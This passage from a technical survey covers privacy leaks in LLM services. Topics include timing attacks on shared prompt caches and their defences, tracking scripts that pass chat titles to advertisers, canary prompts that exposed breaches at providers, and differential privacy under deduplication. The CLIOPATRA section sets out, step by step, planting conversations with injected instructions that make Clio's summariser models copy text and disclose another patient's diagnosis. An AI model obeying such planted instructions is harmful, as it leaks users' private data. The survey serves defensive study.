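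The attacker must finish before the victim's entry leaves the cache. Keys and values take roughly one megabyte per token, so an 80-gigabyte GPU holds fewer than 80,000 tokens, and the attacker's own requests use up some of that space. A good guess at the template helps mainly because the attacker then needs fewer requests.

### Testing for a whole document

Song and colleagues also tested a commercial service over the internet. They built an application that summarises documents with DeepSeek's model and sends all its users' files through one DeepSeek account. The attacker had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and wanted to know which ones another user had uploaded. If the first token of the response arrived within two seconds, the attacker concluded that the document was in the cache. This was right 89% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

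The attacker already has the document and learns only that somebody else is reading it. That alone can be sensitive, for example if a law firm is studying the accounts of a company that its client wants to buy. As with Blacklight, the attacker learns little about any one user from a match on something popular.

### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications store whole answers. GPTCache, an open-source tool, computes an embedding of each question and compares it with those of earlier questions. If the similarity reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, it returns the stored answer without running the model. A match takes milliseconds and a miss can take several seconds, so network noise rarely hides the difference from an attacker.

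Song and colleagues tested this with requests for a meeting agenda about a named patient's treatment. The victim could phrase the request freely, and the attacker wanted to know whether the request combined a particular name with a particular condition. Before each round, the attacker cleared the cache by sending 1,000 unrelated requests.

| Victim's request | Flagged after 1 attempt | Flagged after 5 attempts |
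|---|---|---|
| Right name and condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Right name, other condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Other name, right condition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The study's average false-positive rates are 4.5% and 5.6%, but half of the false cases in these averages are unrelated requests, which are easy to reject. An attacker who wants to know Lindqvist's diagnosis has to tell one condition from another. If Lindqvist has one of ten conditions and the attacker tests each one five times, the attack will probably flag the right one, but also one or two of the other nine.

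The attacker may not need to measure response times, because a match returns the answer the model wrote for the other user. If that answer contains details the attacker didn't supply, the attacker learns them directly.

As a defence, Song and colleagues replace names, addresses and similar details with placeholders before the comparison, then restore the originals in the answer. This adds about 6 milliseconds to a match that takes 140. They don't report how well the attack works afterwards. Their list of details to remove doesn't include diagnoses, but without the name, a match would no longer connect the diagnosis to Lindqvist.

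The attacks differ in what they need from the system and what the attacker must already know:

| Attack | Order of serving | Removal of old entries | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Any | The attacker can clear the cache | Similar system prompts and the tokenizer |
| PromptPeek | Longest match first | The victim's entry must last until the attack ends | The tokenizer, and preferably the template |
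| Whole document | Any | The document must still be in the cache | The full text |
| Match by meaning | Any | The attacker can clear the cache | The kind of request, and details to test |

### A separate cache for each user

The simplest defence is not to share the cache between users. In vLLM, the operator can add a different salt for each user to the fingerprint of a prompt's first block. Each block's fingerprint depends on the previous block's, so prompts with different salts never match. The model then has to process the same text again for each user who sends it.

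After an audit found that 7 of 17 commercial services shared caches between users, providers limited their caches to a single organisation, workspace or similar unit. This stops strangers with separate accounts from testing each other's prompts, but it doesn't protect the document summariser's users from one another, because they all share the developer's account. DeepSeek can't tell these users apart, so the developer would have to give each one a separate salt.

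### Sharing only part of the cache

Three defences are designed to keep some of the sharing. SafeKV (August 2025) keeps new entries private until a detector classifies them as non-sensitive. CacheSolidarity (March 2026) records who created each block, lets another user reuse it once, and then restricts further reuse. KVGov (August 2026) can share a common template and apply a salt from the point where a user's own text begins. It also adds random delays.

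In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) examine what an attacker can still learn with one attempt. They measure the attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty. Under SafeKV, an attacker can still run the same test on any text that the detector clears. The detector can make mistakes, and even harmless text can be revealing. A medical leaflet contains no secrets, but the fact that someone in the hospital has just looked it up might be private.

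CacheSolidarity allows the first reuse of a cached prompt, which is all an attacker needs to test whether another user sent a particular document. Sun and Xiao detected this first reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. The restrictions that follow also leak information, because the point at which reuse stops depends on what the other user sent. Observing these restrictions gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

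KVGov's random delays stopped a simulated version of PromptPeek in which a match took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50. The delays have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, a little under half of that 45-millisecond gap. A match on a long document saves far more time, which makes it harder to hide with delays of this size, and an attacker can also reduce the effect of the delays by averaging response times over several requests.

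### What Mirage's proof covers

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps one cache for all users and delays replies only when a user seems to be guessing another user's prompt. Reconstructing a prompt requires trying many continuations of the same beginning, so Mirage counts the new continuations each user tries after a sensitive beginning. By default, it answers the first at full speed, and the second triggers a lockdown.

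During a lockdown, Mirage holds each reply until nearly the longest time an uncached prompt would normally take. It delays every token by the same amount, because later tokens would otherwise arrive in a revealing burst. It also shuffles the order of replies, which blocks attacks like PromptPeek. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage cut the success rate of a timing attack based on the work of Song and colleagues from 92.4% to 0.2%. The success rate of an attack based on the order of replies fell from 68.8% to zero.

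The proof derives the minimum number of guesses from a limit on how much each reply can reveal. If a secret has 30 bits of uncertainty and each reply reveals at most one bit, the attacker needs at least 30 guesses to recover it reliably. In a lockdown, replies are delayed and each reveals at most δ bits, where δ measures how much matches and misses still differ in timing. If one guess is undelayed and δ is 0.06 for the rest, the minimum rises to nearly 500 guesses.

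This holds under three assumptions:

- All guesses count towards the same sensitive beginning, and the lockdown has already started.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more.
- The arrival times of the first token differ between matches and misses by no more than δ.

The last assumption includes much of what a reader might expect the proof to establish. Yan and Zhang estimate δ by training classifiers to tell matches from misses, so a better classifier could raise the estimate. The value of 0.06 comes from a classifier with an AUC of 0.53. On the 14-billion-parameter model, another classifier that used the gaps between tokens reached an AUC of 0.63, which by the same conversion would give a δ of 0.26 and a minimum of about 110 guesses.

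A diagnosis with 20 possibilities has just over four bits of uncertainty, so it is also much easier to guess than a 30-bit secret. Mirage pools the counts for anonymous users but keeps a separate count for each authenticated user, so that doctors who work on the same record don't trigger a lockdown for one another. An attacker with 20 accounts could therefore apparently test all 20 diagnoses at full speed. An attacker who wants to know whether somebody has uploaded a particular document needs only the one free attempt.

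### Where the saved time goes

Mirage controls the timing of the guess's own reply. Sun and Xiao show that an attacker can learn the same thing from other requests.

Programs like vLLM work in steps, and each step has room for a fixed number of tokens (2,048 on the GPU in the main experiments). A prompt that matches the cache takes up less room, so the requests behind it are processed sooner. An attacker can therefore send a guess with short, unrelated requests before and after it, and watch when the unrelated ones finish. Delaying the reply to the guess doesn't prevent this, because the server has already started on the next request.

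On an otherwise idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Each request gained the full saving because they were all waiting for the one at the front. By choosing lengths that exactly filled the steps, Sun and Xiao made even a 16-token match move most of the following requests a whole step earlier, about 156 milliseconds.

They then added other users' traffic from a recorded trace, up to half the server's capacity. A single attempt still detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. KVGov's random delays hardly reduced the advantage. To bring it down to 0.1 on an idle server, each reply needed an average random delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the match.

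Sun and Xiao also give a general argument that hiding matches means giving up the savings. A user experiences the service only through its replies, so any benefit the user can notice is also information. Suppose that no attacker within the rate limits can detect a cached text with an advantage above ε. Then the text of k other accounts can change the average of any quantity a user observes by at most R · k · ε, where R is the range of that quantity. For example, if waits range from 0 to 10 seconds, one other account's text can shorten the average wait by at most 0.1 seconds when ε is 0.01, and not at all when ε is zero.

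The provider can still keep the saved GPU time, which it gets as idle time. But it can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a match. In an illustrative calculation for a fully loaded server, these margins add up to the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

The bound is much looser for many accounts together. With 1,000 accounts and an ε of 0.001, it allows any change up to the full range. By this argument, one person's text can't produce a large gain without a matching leak, but thousands of people's texts combined might.

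### Hiding matches in a large service

The same researchers, Sun and Xiao, use this room in *Isonomy* (2026), a second system from November designed for clusters of many servers. Isonomy treats every request as separate by default, even within one account. A request can reuse anyone's cached work, but the system holds the reply until it would have been ready without that work. The reuse gives the provider more capacity, which shortens queues for users at busy times.

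A cluster usually sends a prompt to the server that has already cached its beginning. Without a cached match, the prompt might have gone to another server with a longer or shorter queue, so Isonomy works out which server that would have been and reproduces the timing the prompt would have had there. Mirage estimates the delay for the server that actually handled the prompt, which Sun and Xiao consider secure only on a single server. When they changed Isonomy to estimate the delay that way, their probes detected matches.

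With the correct timing, the estimated advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 for an unprotected cache. This result covers only the reply to the guess. Isonomy does nothing about the requests behind it, so it is safe only where those requests reveal nothing.

Sun and Xiao tested that condition on services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent either a very long or a very short prompt, with short requests just before and after it. The long prompt clearly slowed its own reply, but the neighbouring requests showed no effect beyond measurement noise. In the main comparison, the upper bounds on their advantage in telling the long prompt from the short one were between 0.019 and 0.037.

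A large service probably spreads requests over so many machines that an attacker's requests rarely queue behind one another. The test covered only one small model from each company, so results might differ for other models or at quieter hours. A hospital that runs its assistant on a single GPU has the conditions in which the attack through neighbouring requests worked best.

### What the defences cost

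Researchers measured the costs below on different models and workloads, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Defence | What an attacker can still learn | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per account | Prompts from other users of the same account | 44–46% longer median wait on a 14-billion-parameter model for Yan and Zhang; 5–20% less throughput for Sun and Xiao |
| SafeKV | Whether someone sent a text that the detector cleared | Almost none on public text; repeated work on sensitive text |
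| CacheSolidarity | The first reuse of a text, and where later reuse stops | Loss of most repeated reuse between users |
| KVGov | Use of a shared template | Random delays, and no reuse of text after the template |
| Mirage | One guess per user, and the effect on neighbouring requests | About 1 millisecond normally; a wait of 418 milliseconds instead of 151 in a lockdown |
| Isonomy | Little, if neighbouring requests reveal nothing | About 2% less throughput; matches wait 0.34 seconds longer on average |

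The Isonomy figures are for the faster of its two versions, which predicts how long the skipped work would have taken. The other version runs substitute work instead, using other users' requests where they fit. Its reply times don't depend on the prediction, but in the main tests it had lower throughput than separate caches for each account.

Separate caches reduce throughput more when different accounts often send the same text. The 5% loss comes from a workload where users mostly continued their own conversations, and the 20% loss from one where they often sent the same documents as other accounts. For the hospital, dividing the cache at the end of the template, as KVGov does, looks like a good compromise even without the random delays. Everyone would share the cached system prompt, which reveals nothing about a user if every request contains it, and each doctor's own text would stay in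 a separate cache.

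## What do logging, analytics and usage reports disclose about users?

A company that records users' prompts has the full text and may pass it on. This is direct disclosure, because the recipient gets the text without probing a component or inferring anything from its behaviour. A privacy side channel requires that extra work. For example, an attacker who times a shared cache has to guess another user's prompt and test each guess. Random thresholds and delays make such inferences less certain, but they don't protect text that a component sends out in full.

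Published reports on how people use a model resemble a side channel. They contain summaries instead of conversations, but a reader may be able to work out what one person wrote, especially if the reader has planted their own conversations among those summarized.

### How a tracking script collects a conversation

Website owners often add short programs, called scripts, from advertising or analytics companies to their pages to count visits or measure which advertisements lead to purchases. The browser runs these scripts as part of the page, so they can read most of its contents, including the title. On a chatbot's website, the title is often a summary of the conversation.

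Suppose the hospital runs a public chatbot with such a script, and Lindqvist uses it:

1. Lindqvist registers. The script copies the email address from the form and sends it to the tracking company, along with an identifier from a cookie.
2. Lindqvist asks whether ibuprofen is safe with asthma. The chatbot answers, names the conversation "Ibuprofen and asthma", and makes this the page title.
3. Lindqvist opens another conversation and later returns to this one. The script treats the return as a new page view, reads the title and sends it with the same identifier.
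4. The tracking company can now connect the title to the email address.

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) looked for such transfers on 42 platforms, of which 25 were general chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law. In May 2026 they used each one by hand in a fresh browser, accepting all cookies. On the general chatbots, they asked about the weather in one conversation and a dentist in another, then switched between the two. They recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the prompts and conversation titles.

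Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine sent prompts word for word. Both totals seem to count iAsk twice, once as a study aid and once as a wellbeing companion. Each time the researchers submitted a prompt to You.com, it sent Google an average of 92 requests containing that prompt.

These recordings didn't show which action or script caused each transfer, so the researchers repeated the test on nine of the general chatbots with VisibleV8, a modified browser that logs every operation a page's scripts perform. They ran separate sessions for submitting a prompt, opening an earlier conversation, deleting one, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button. If the same script read a conversation's title and then contacted a tracking company, the researchers linked the two events. Six chatbots leaked a prompt or title as soon as the user submitted a prompt,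 and all nine leaked when the user opened an earlier conversation.

| What the script reads | Example | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | Google Analytics, Meta Pixel | A summary of the conversation |
| Page address | Google Ads on You.com | The prompt, because You.com put it in the address |
| Text across the page | Microsoft Clarity on ZenoChat and Writesonic | The prompt, even before the conversation has a title |
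| The item a user clicks | Amplitude on Manus | The title of an earlier conversation |

Clarity collects so much because it is a session replay tool, which lets the website's owner play back a visit. Replacing every title with "Chat" would stop the most common leak but wouldn't affect a tool like this.

Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. On eight of them, one company received both the address and the conversation, and on six of those the researchers saw an identifier or a shared request that connected the two. Some scripts sent a hash of the email address instead, which gives little protection because a company that already has the address can compute the same hash and compare.

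Several platforms state in their privacy notices that they don't sell or share data for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have realised what the scripts collect by default. This seems plausible, since the scripts work the same way on any website, and some operators acted once the problem was known. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it.

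The study covers two weeks, one location in the United States, and users who accept all cookies, so it doesn't measure what happens to people who decline them. It also doesn't show what the tracking companies did with the text. It may have missed some leaks, because a search for exact prompts and titles can miss text that a script has shortened or encrypted.

### Links that open the whole conversation

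*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (September 2026), covered fewer services but included mobile apps and tested different cookie choices. It examined the websites of nine prominent providers and the Android apps of the eight that have one. Six of the websites and three of the apps sent conversation URLs, titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies. A screenshot can include the model's answer as well as the question.

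Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies, which probably increased the number of leaks they found, because some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies. The two studies' totals aren't directly comparable, because Oliveira and colleagues also count a conversation's address as a disclosure.

Several providers gave conversations permanent links that anyone could open without logging in. A long, random link protects a page only while the link stays secret, and tracking scripts routinely collect page addresses. A tracking company that received such a link could read the entire conversation, even if its script had collected nothing else. Oliveira and colleagues show that this was possible, which doesn't mean that any tracking company did it. A provider can prevent such access by requiring the conversation's owner to log in to view it.

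### Two million planted secrets

Researchers can watch a tracking script because it runs in their own browser, but they can't normally see what happens to a prompt on a provider's servers. To detect leaks there, the security company Dragos planted secrets in prompts and waited for somebody to use them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos sent about two million such prompts and found breaches at three providers.

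KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos planted traceable secrets, called canaries, in prompts it sent between July and November 2026. The canaries were unique web links and working login keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys belonged to empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Because each canary appeared in only one prompt, Dragos could trace its use to that prompt and to the model, route and privacy setting involved.

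The largest breach involved a couple of hundred keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attackers stole every request from those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. Some keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, but the provider has not publicly confirmed this.

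At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing a prompt after processing it. The setting can't protect a request from someone who copies it on arrival.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in, when sellers on a marketplace for model access offered the lowest prices, switched on logging, and kept the prompts that customers sent. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one person in France who took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same person tested several AWS keys, including one that came through a routing service that forwarded some requests to the marketplace without telling its customers. A hospital could have exposed patients' letters in the same way, even if it had carefully checked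 its supplier's privacy policy.

OpenRouter, a large gateway that passes requests to many providers, responded within days. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three with breaches. But OpenRouter links to a notice in which one provider, Together, reports a leak of prompts from June and July, so Dragos isn't the only source of evidence that providers leaked prompts.

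### What a used canary proves

A login attempt with a planted key is strong evidence that someone, or their program, obtained the key from the prompt. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence, because many systems open links automatically.

Dragos found that one Chinese AI company had fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified the company as MiniMax. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitor had extracted links from some requests, logged them, and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax says it has disabled this process on the routes it has confirmed and has deleted the links.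 In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

The explanation would account for the automatic visits without anyone having read a prompt, but it doesn't fully explain another observation. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on the workplace app Feishu, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt, but a log of links alone would have been enough. The people involved may have been investigating Dragos's report, but they still had access to part of a prompt more than three weeks after it was sent.

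| Observation | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A login attempt with the key | Someone or something extracted the key and tried it | Which system leaked it, if the request passed through several |
| A visit to the link | Some system obtained the link | Whether a person saw it, and whether anyone kept the rest of the prompt |
| No activity | Nothing | Whether someone has a copy and hasn't used it |

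The canaries also provide no direct evidence of what happened to other customers' prompts. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too. That is a reasonable conclusion for the periods when the attackers took every planted request, since the provider handled these alongside ordinary ones. It doesn't establish how many real prompts they took over the whole five months.

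### How Clio summarises conversations

Providers also publish information about their users on purpose. Anthropic uses a system called Clio, recently renamed Anthropic Insights, to study what people use its Claude models for. Clio produces its reports in five steps:

1. A small language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as "asks about asthma medication", under instructions to leave out identifying details.
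2. Clio computes an embedding of each description and groups similar ones.
3. It removes groups with too few conversations or users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
4. A larger model reads a random sample of descriptions from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
5. Another model rates the privacy of each summary on a scale of 1 to 5, and Clio discards those that score below 3.

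*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, reports that these layers reduced private information to undetectable levels in an analysis of 5,000 conversations. This is good evidence about accidental leaks, in which a patient's details slip through every layer, but it is little evidence about leaks caused by someone who writes conversations to defeat the layers.

The third step assumes that a summary of 50 conversations can't reveal much about any one of them. This holds if the other 49 come from unrelated people, but an attacker can write all 49.

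### Filling a group with fake conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, built an attack on this weakness. The attacker knows Lindqvist's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. If the minimum group size is 50, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes a message containing the details they know about Lindqvist, so that Clio will group it with Lindqvist's conversation.
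2. The attacker adds an instruction telling the model that writes the summaries to include the other patient's private information.
3. The attacker wraps all this in another instruction, which tells the first model to copy the text unchanged instead of describing it. The message ends with "say ok", so that Claude's reply adds nothing to the description.
4. The attacker sends the message 49 times, using several accounts if necessary.
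5. If Lindqvist's conversation joins the group, it brings the total to 50, and Clio publishes a summary that may name the diagnosis. If it doesn't, Clio removes the group.

Choosing 49 is the same trick as planting T − 1 copies against activation clustering, but this attack doesn't depend on the exact number. An attacker who doesn't know the minimum can send more messages, because the planted instructions extract the diagnosis.

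The researchers tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical conversations mixed into real ones from a public collection. The attack recovered the diagnosis in up to 65% of cases, and nearly all of its confident answers were correct. With 100,000 conversations, the attack succeeded less often but was about as precise. The model that checks the summaries failed to detect major leaks, and the attacker could make detection harder by having the diagnosis written in disguised form.

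This is a privacy side channel in the full sense, but it is less clear whether the attack would work on the live system. When the researchers contacted Anthropic, the company acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access restrictions.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's protection now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, potentially millions. They think an attacker could do this, and the copying campaigns against Claude reached that scale. But volume alone may not be enough if a report covers only a random sample of conversations. With a 1% sample, the attacker would need to send about 4,900 messages to get 49 into it, and the sample would still have only a 1% chance of including Lindqvist's conversation.

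In August 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers run studies with Clio and published the resulting summaries. It also commissioned an external audit, in which the testers couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider the possibility that an outside researcher, or someone they know, could plant conversations. The objection is fair because someone who knows a study's design can tailor planted conversations to it. The audit's result and the attack's success rate are compatible because they concern attackers with different abilities.

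### Publishing noisy counts instead

Clio's summary writer can follow hidden instructions because it reads text derived from the conversations. *Urania* (2025) proposes a system with a differential privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on a language model working as intended. A model extracts keywords from the conversations, and the system groups the conversations with a differentially private algorithm. It counts the keywords in each group, adds random noise to the counts, and releases only keywords that are common enough. A model then writes the summary from those keywords, so a planted instruction can't make it repeat a sentence from Lindqvist's conversation.

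Suppose, as a simplified example, that each conversation contributes one keyword and the system publishes any diagnosis with a count of at least 50. The attacker plants 49 conversations for each of 20 possible diagnoses. Without noise, Lindqvist's conversation brings the count for the right diagnosis to 50, and only that diagnosis appears. If the system adds noise from the Laplace distribution (a standard choice) with an epsilon of 1, the right diagnosis appears 50% of the time and each wrong one about 18% of the time. On average, the system publishes three or four wrong diagnoses, whether or not it publishes the right one. Planting more conversations doesn't help the attacker, because the guarantee holds whatever the other records contain.

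This protection has a price:

- **Rare subjects:** Noise of a few units hardly matters for a keyword with a count of 10,000, but it can hide one with a count of 30 or make its count useless. Clio also drops small groups, but it doesn't distort the groups it keeps.
- **Detail:** The keywords "ibuprofen" and "asthma" don't show whether people are asking if the drug is safe or reporting a bad reaction. Clio can make that distinction because its summary writer reads whole descriptions.
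- **Repeated reports:** Each new report on the same conversations adds to the total privacy loss, so the operator has to limit the number of reports or add more noise. Repeated Clio reports may also reveal more, but Clio provides no formal measure of how much.

Evidence on how the two designs compare in practice is limited. *Urania* reports that its system was more robust than Simple-Clio, a simplified stand-in for Anthropic's system, in an empirical privacy test that the paper describes as a conceptual demonstration. A more informative comparison would run the CLIOPATRA attack on both systems with the same conversations and measure how many true findings about users each one still reports.

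## Does a differential privacy guarantee survive these components?

The usual proof for differentially private training starts from the filtered dataset, so it doesn't cover the filtering. It also doesn't cover any memorization filter, which reads the raw data again after training. Omitting either step can make the stated ε far too low.

### What DP-SGD protects

Ordinary training takes a batch of records, computes a gradient for each one, and moves the weights by the average. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, describe how DP-SGD changes each step:

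1. The algorithm draws a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes each record's gradient and clips it, which means shortening any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise.
4. It moves the weights by the noisy average, multiplied by a step size.

With weights θ, step size η and a batch B of records z with gradients g(z), the update is

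θ ← θ − η · [ (1/|B|) · Σ clip(g(z)) + noise ], where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

Clipping limits the sensitivity of the step. If the clipping threshold C is 1 and the batch has 4,096 records, one record can shift the average by only about 1/4,096, however unusual the record is. The developer can then add enough noise to mask a shift of that size.

The privacy loss builds up over thousands of steps. According to Nasr and colleagues, adding the losses from each step gives an ε above 10,000 for an accurate network, which is too large to guarantee anything. More careful accounting, which tracks the whole distribution of the loss, proves an ε below 10 for the same algorithm.

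Once training ends, the developer can do anything with the weights without weakening the guarantee, as long as nothing uses the training records again. A memorization filter breaks this condition because it uses those records to check the model's outputs.

### One record can change 256 others

If an attacker plants 256 pictures around a target in the hub-and-spoke pattern, the datasets collected with and without the target differ in one record. Deduplication keeps all 256 planted pictures when the target is absent, but at most one picture from the group when the target is present.

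The proof for DP-SGD compares datasets that differ in one record. A rule called group privacy extends it to larger differences. If δ is zero, changing k records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε at 1, this limit is about 2.7 for one record and about 10¹¹¹ for 256. The δ term also grows with k. If it is one in 100,000 for one record, it passes 1 at about a dozen records, and the guarantee then no longer limits what can leak.

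Group privacy gives only an upper limit, so the real leak may be much smaller. The limit also depends on the deduplication method. If the tool removes only exact copies of whole records, adding one record can remove or replace at most one other, so the filtered datasets differ in at most two records and ε at most doubles. The attack on exact deduplication described earlier succeeded because the classifier had memorised a single mislabelled picture, and DP-SGD limits this kind of memorisation.

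Removing repeated passages from text is riskier, even with exact matching, because one long document can share a different passage with each of many others. Adding that document to the dataset can therefore change all the others.

### A filter that reads the records after training

Suppose the hospital trains its assistant with DP-SGD and then adds a filter that blocks any sentence found in its letters. An attacker uses the repetition prompt to make the model write "Lindqvist was diagnosed with asthma". If no letter contains the sentence, the model writes it, say, 99% of the time. If one letter does, the model never writes it. The definition of differential privacy would then require

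0.99 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

No ε satisfies the differential privacy inequality unless δ is at least 0.99. This is what Debenedetti and colleagues mean by the filter's unbounded sensitivity.

The hospital could randomize the filter itself, but a useful filter can't have a strong privacy guarantee. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, the filter can let an absent sentence through at most 2.7 times as often as one that occurs in a single letter. If it blocks 90% of the sentences in the letters, it lets 10% of them through, so it can let through at most 27% of other sentences and must block at least 73% of harmless text.

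### Measuring the broken guarantee

Debenedetti and colleagues tested deduplication combined with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. They picked one target picture at random, added 256 near-copies, and deduplicated with imagededup's default settings. They trained 128 models on data collected with or without the target, using batches of 4,096 and a δ of one in 100,000. They tried to infer from each model whether the near-copies had survived deduplication.

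An auditor can turn an attack's success into a lower bound on ε by rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on the TPR:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

A second bound follows from exchanging the two datasets. Because an experiment only estimates the error rates, auditors replace them with the upper ends of their confidence intervals, FPR⁺ and FNR⁺, where the false-negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR:

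ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − FPR⁺ − δ) / FNR⁺), ln((1 − FNR⁺ − δ) / FPR⁺), 0 }.

Debenedetti and colleagues report true ε values of at least 7.5, 17 and 22 where the stated values were 1, 1.5 and 3. An ε of 7.5 lets one record change a probability by a factor of about 1,800, compared with 2.7 for an ε of 1. They stress that their code and the analysis of DP-SGD were both correct, since the stated ε applies only to the filtered dataset.

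However, the formula above can't produce such large numbers from 128 models. If the attack made no errors on 128 models of each kind, the true error rates could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence, which gives a lower bound on ε of 3.5. With 64 models of each kind, the bound would be 2.8. To show this way that ε is at least 22, the attack would have to make no errors on about 13 billion models of each kind.

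Debenedetti and colleagues don't name their estimator, but they cite two papers on auditing led by Milad Nasr, from 2021 and 2023. The 2021 work counts errors as above. The 2023 work adds a method that assumes the attacker's task is like telling apart two bell curves of equal width. It estimates the distance μ between their centres,

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR⁺) − Φ⁻¹(FNR⁺),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. It then finds the ε that satisfies

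δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

With no errors on 128 models of each kind, μ is about 3.8 and ε about 22.8, just above the highest published figure. The published figures therefore almost certainly come from this estimator or a close variant. (With 64 models of each kind, it couldn't exceed about 18, so the researchers probably trained 128 on each dataset.)

The method needs so few models because it infers the chance of rare results from common ones. In a test by Nasr and colleagues, it came close to the true ε with 1,000 observations, whereas counting errors required 100 million. But its accuracy depends on the errors following a Gaussian curve, and Nasr and colleagues warn that they fit one poorly when the algorithm draws random batches, as DP-SGD does. With 256 near-copies, each batch of 4,096 would contain about 21 of them, so the random draw would matter less than for a single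 record, but Debenedetti and colleagues report no check that the curve fits. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) also assumes a Gaussian curve, but for algorithms whose audit measurements are known to converge to one.

The experiment can still support a weaker conclusion without the assumption. If the published figures came from the Gaussian estimator, the attack's error rates can be calculated from them and put into the first formula. The last column below lists the resulting bounds for equal false-positive and false-negative rates, which give the lowest values.

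| Stated ε | Published lower bound | Implied upper limit on each error rate | Lower bound from counting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 21% | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 17 | 6% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 22 | 3% | 3.4 |

All three remain above the stated ε, though two do so only by small margins. The evidence that deduplication broke the guarantee is therefore stronger than the evidence of how badly it did so.

### Including the filter in the proof

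A developer could instead calculate what the preprocessing costs and report a higher ε. Hu and colleagues do this with two measures of how much one record can affect the treatment of the others:

- **Δ∞** is the largest number of other records whose processed version changes.
- **Δ₂** is the furthest that any one of them can move, on a scale where deleting a record counts as 1.

They also need a guarantee for training that accounts for the size of these changes, and they start from Rényi differential privacy. The ordinary definition limits the ratio between a result's probabilities under two datasets, while the Rényi version limits an average of that ratio raised to a power α. A larger α gives more weight to the most revealing results.

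Rényi differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record. Hu and colleagues' variant, smooth Rényi differential privacy, allows any number of records to differ, as long as the distances between their old and new versions total at most τ. For example, a hundred records that each move by 0.01 count the same as one record that moves by 1.

The proof of their main theorem takes two collections that differ in one letter and constructs a third dataset between them. This has the differing letter as processed in the first collection, and all other letters as processed in the second. It differs from the second processed collection in one record, which costs the ordinary privacy loss ε(α). It differs from the first only in how preprocessing treated the other letters, a total distance of at most Δ₂Δ∞, which costs the smooth loss ε̃(α, Δ₂Δ∞). Combining the two gives, for any c above 1,

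ε̂(α) ≤ [(αc − 1) / (c(α − 1))] · ε̃(αc, Δ₂Δ∞) + ε((αc − 1) / (c − 1)),

or the same expression with the roles of ε and ε̃ exchanged, whichever is larger.

The result is much simpler for the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise to a number computed from the data. If p stands for Δ∞, deduplication followed by this mechanism has a total privacy loss of at most

ε · (1 + p).

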